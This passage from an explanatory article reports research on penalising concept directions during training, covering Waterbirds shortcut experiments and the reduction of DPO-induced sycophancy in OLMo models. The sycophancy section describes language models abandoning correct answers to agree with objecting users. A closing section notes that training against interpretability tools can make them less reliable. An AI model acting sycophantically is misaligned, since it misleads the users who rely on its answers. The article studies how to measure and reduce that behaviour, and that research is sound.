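In heatmaps of the retrained networks, the penalty on the concept direction reduced the shortcut's scores most reliably, while the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues tended to fail on the brightness and hidden-message shortcuts. Heatmaps are themselves attributions, so they are weaker evidence than a test that removes the shortcut.

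### Estimating the direction

The simplest estimate of v is the difference of means:

v = δ/‖δ‖, where δ = (average z with the concept) − (average z without it).

The two groups of images must be balanced in everything except the concept. If every image with water also showed a waterbird, δ would include the bird. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire therefore placed each of 64 birds on both land and water to find a direction for the background.

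Another option is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from z, and use its weights as the direction. But the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose that the concept t is −1 or 1, that n is an unrelated quantity, and that

z = (t + n, n).

The difference of means points along (1, 0). A probe can recover t exactly as z₁ − z₂, so it points along (1, −1). The readout s(z) = z₁ + z₂ has zero slope along the probe's direction, yet changing t from −1 to 1 raises its output by 2. Its slope along the difference of means is 1. A readout with zero slope in that direction can use only z₂, which doesn't depend on t.

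Dreyer and colleagues compared estimated directions with the true one by adding the shortcut to images and recording how the activations moved. A direction based on correlation, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference of means, had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from probes.

The choice of direction also affects the outcome of training. In an experiment by Fel and colleagues with a frozen encoder, the same penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90% along the difference of means, about 80% along the direction of a logistic-regression probe, and 61% to 63% along that of a least-squares probe. A small slope therefore indicates low dependence on a concept only if the direction represents that concept accurately.

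Penalising a concept may also require more than one direction. Fel and colleagues trained a readout to detect collapsed lungs, using X-rays in which every affected patient had a chest drain and nobody else did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, against 56.0% for a readout trained on balanced data. A language model that saw no drain labels then picked out internal features that looked unrelated to the disease. Penalising eight directions derived from these features worked better than penalising one, and some of these penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0%. But the researchers needed drain labels to choose the settings, and each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

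### Five quantities to penalise

Once a developer knows the direction, they can penalise any attribution that measures the readout's response to a. The table shows five of the attributions that Fel and colleagues compare, each applied to the cubic s = 3a² − 2a³, which is flat at a = 0 and a = 1.

| Attribution | What it computes | Value at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope in a | 0 |
| Gradient times input | a times the slope | 0 |
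| Noise | Change in s after adding a random number to a (here 0.1) | −0.03 |
| Deletion | Change in s after setting a to 0 | −1 |
| Swapping | Change in s after giving a the value from another example (here 0) | −1 |

For a linear readout of fixed activations, penalising any of the five measures leads to the same solutions, provided the task can be solved without the concept. For a nonlinear readout such as the cubic, the measures can differ. Deletion and swapping make finite changes, so they detect a dependence that both gradient-based scores miss.

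### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. In the version Fel and colleagues built, all 2,066 training birds appear on the matching background, so a model can predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test set shows each of 256 other birds on both backgrounds.

The experiments used DINOv2, a pretrained image network, with a new readout on top. Training the whole network without a penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. A network that used only the background would have misclassified every bird on the wrong background and scored 0%, so this network was using both the bird and the background. Penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Penalties at an intermediate layer raised it to between 85.9% (gradient times input) and 93.8% (swapping). With a frozen encoder, all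 seven penalties tested reached more than 94%.

The gain over training without a penalty is far too large to be chance, but the order of the penalties is less certain. Each group has 128 test images, so the best and worst penalties differ by about six images at the last layer, although the figures are averages over three training runs. The gap at the intermediate layer is about ten images. The readout from that layer includes all the later layers, so its slope may vary more over a realistic change of background. This could explain why swapping, which makes a change of realistic size, did best.

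A model penalised for depending on a concept through one fixed direction can still depend on it through another. Fel and colleagues therefore re-estimated the direction every 100 training steps when the encoder could change.

They also used penalties to choose between two legitimate features. They trained two readouts on a frozen network, one to recognise chain saws by the saw and the other by the wood being cut. Covering the saw in the images lowered the first readout's logit by about 63%, while covering the wood raised it. Covering the wood lowered the second readout's logit by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. Here too, the evidence that the penalties had changed what the readouts depended on came from large changes to the input.

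### Not using a concept and not representing it

A network can become independent of the background if its readout stops using the background or its encoder stops representing it. The two kinds of penalty differ in which of these changes they encourage.

Let g be the slope of the readout in the concept. The gradient penalty for one example is g², and the penalty on gradient times input is a²g². Treating a and g as separate quantities, the derivatives of the second penalty are

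2a²g with respect to g, and 2ag² with respect to a.

Training can therefore lower this penalty by making the readout less sensitive or by making the encoder produce smaller values of a. The gradient penalty doesn't explicitly contain a. In a ReLU readout, g stays constant as long as no unit switches on or off, so the penalty gives the encoder no training signal. In a smooth readout, g varies with a, so the encoder does receive a signal, but only through the readout's curvature.

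The gradient alone depends on the scale of the activations, so it helps to multiply it by the activation a. If the encoder doubles a and a linear readout halves its weight, the output stays the same. The penalty on the squared gradient falls to a quarter, but the penalty on gradient times input doesn't change.

Fel and colleagues observed both outcomes at the last layer of DINOv2, where they tracked the average activations for the four combinations of bird and background. Under the gradient penalty, the four averages moved but stayed apart, so the network still represented the background. Under the penalty on gradient times input, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird.

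Some information about the background survived the merging. In one set of runs, the researchers trained new classifiers to identify the background from the activations, and measured how often an image with water scored higher than an image with land. This figure fell from 0.98 to 0.84 during training; guessing would give 0.5. At the intermediate layer, the background remained almost perfectly detectable under all the penalties, including gradient times input. A penalty that contains the activation therefore makes it possible for the encoder to drop the concept, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

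A developer who wants to keep the concept in the network can treat *a* as a constant during the backward pass, so that the penalty acts only through the slope. When Fel and colleagues gradually restored the gradient through *a*, the network abruptly stopped representing the background along its original direction. This happened sooner with a stronger penalty.

Both outcomes can produce the same labels on Waterbirds, but a model needs the concept for other tasks. For example, a language model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. A model that no longer represents harmfulness would produce harmful answers more easily, whereas one that still represents it can use it to refuse requests and ignore it elsewhere.

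### Sycophancy

The same method can be applied to language models that agree with users too readily. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures this tendency with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answers correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, and the sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

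For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the chosen response in each pair over the rejected one. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The rate was 35% after training on only these pairs, and 0.6% when the chosen and rejected responses were swapped.

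The training examples looked harmless. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. None showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples that appeared most responsible had little effect. A developer therefore has no obvious passages to mask or delete.

The preference margin measures how strongly a model favours the chosen response. Fel and colleagues penalised the margin's dependence on a direction for sycophancy, which they computed as the difference between the mean activations for replies that gave in and replies that held firm. Before using a direction in training, they tested it by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations. The best candidate could move the share of changed answers anywhere between 0% and 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%.

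Penalising gradient times input kept the 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of DPO's improvement on six benchmarks. Filtering the data, changing the rewards of individual examples and adding special prompts worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, at strengths between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is the least certain, because DPO had raised its sycophancy less.

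Swapping and noise failed in this setting, although swapping had been the best penalty at the intermediate layer on Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need some sign of the behaviour in the training examples. The formulas for a linear readout suggest a similar explanation for swapping. The average penalty is g² times twice the variance of a for swapping, but g² times the average of a² for gradient times input. If a has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, g² is multiplied by 0.02 for swapping and by about 100 for gradient times input. At the same strength, the swapping penalty would be about 5,000 times weaker, even though the readout is equally sensitive to the concept.

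A further experiment suggests that the successful penalty acted largely through the encoder. The researchers replaced some layers of the model trained with ordinary DPO with those of the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive layers around the one where the penalty applied reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Replacing single layers above that point did not reduce sycophancy. If the readout had become less sensitive to sycophancy, some of the effect should have come from those later layers. However, a newly trained linear classifier could perfectly separate replies that gave in from replies that held firm, so the model still represented the concept.

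### Judging the result by behaviour

The experiments show that an attribution penalty can be a useful training signal, but not that its final size measures how much dependence remains. For Waterbirds, the evidence is accuracy on the same birds with different backgrounds, and for sycophancy it is how often the model abandons a correct answer. Fel and colleagues say that a lower penalty doesn't establish that the unwanted behaviour has gone.

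The penalties' results also differed in ways that the theorem for linear readouts, which justifies them all, can't predict. Gradient times input did worst at the intermediate layer on Waterbirds and best on sycophancy. A developer with a new task would have to try several penalties and compare them with a behavioural test.

The behavioural test for sycophancy used only multiple-choice questions followed by an objection, the same format the researchers used to find the direction. A low rate of sycophancy on this test doesn't show whether the model also flatters users less or agrees less with their opinions.

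The strongest general criticism is of using interpretability tools in training at all. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Goodfire's earlier work, warns that optimising a model against such a tool eventually makes the tool less reliable, but leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids this. In one sycophancy run, the original direction did become slightly worse at distinguishing the two kinds of reply, with its score falling from 0.981 before training to 0.931 after, where 1 is perfect.

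No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments of Fel and colleagues. Earlier work by Dreyer and colleagues gives some independent support for penalising concept directions in image classifiers, across four datasets and three network designs, but they kept the encoder frozen. The results for encoders that change during training, and for language models, come from a single team.
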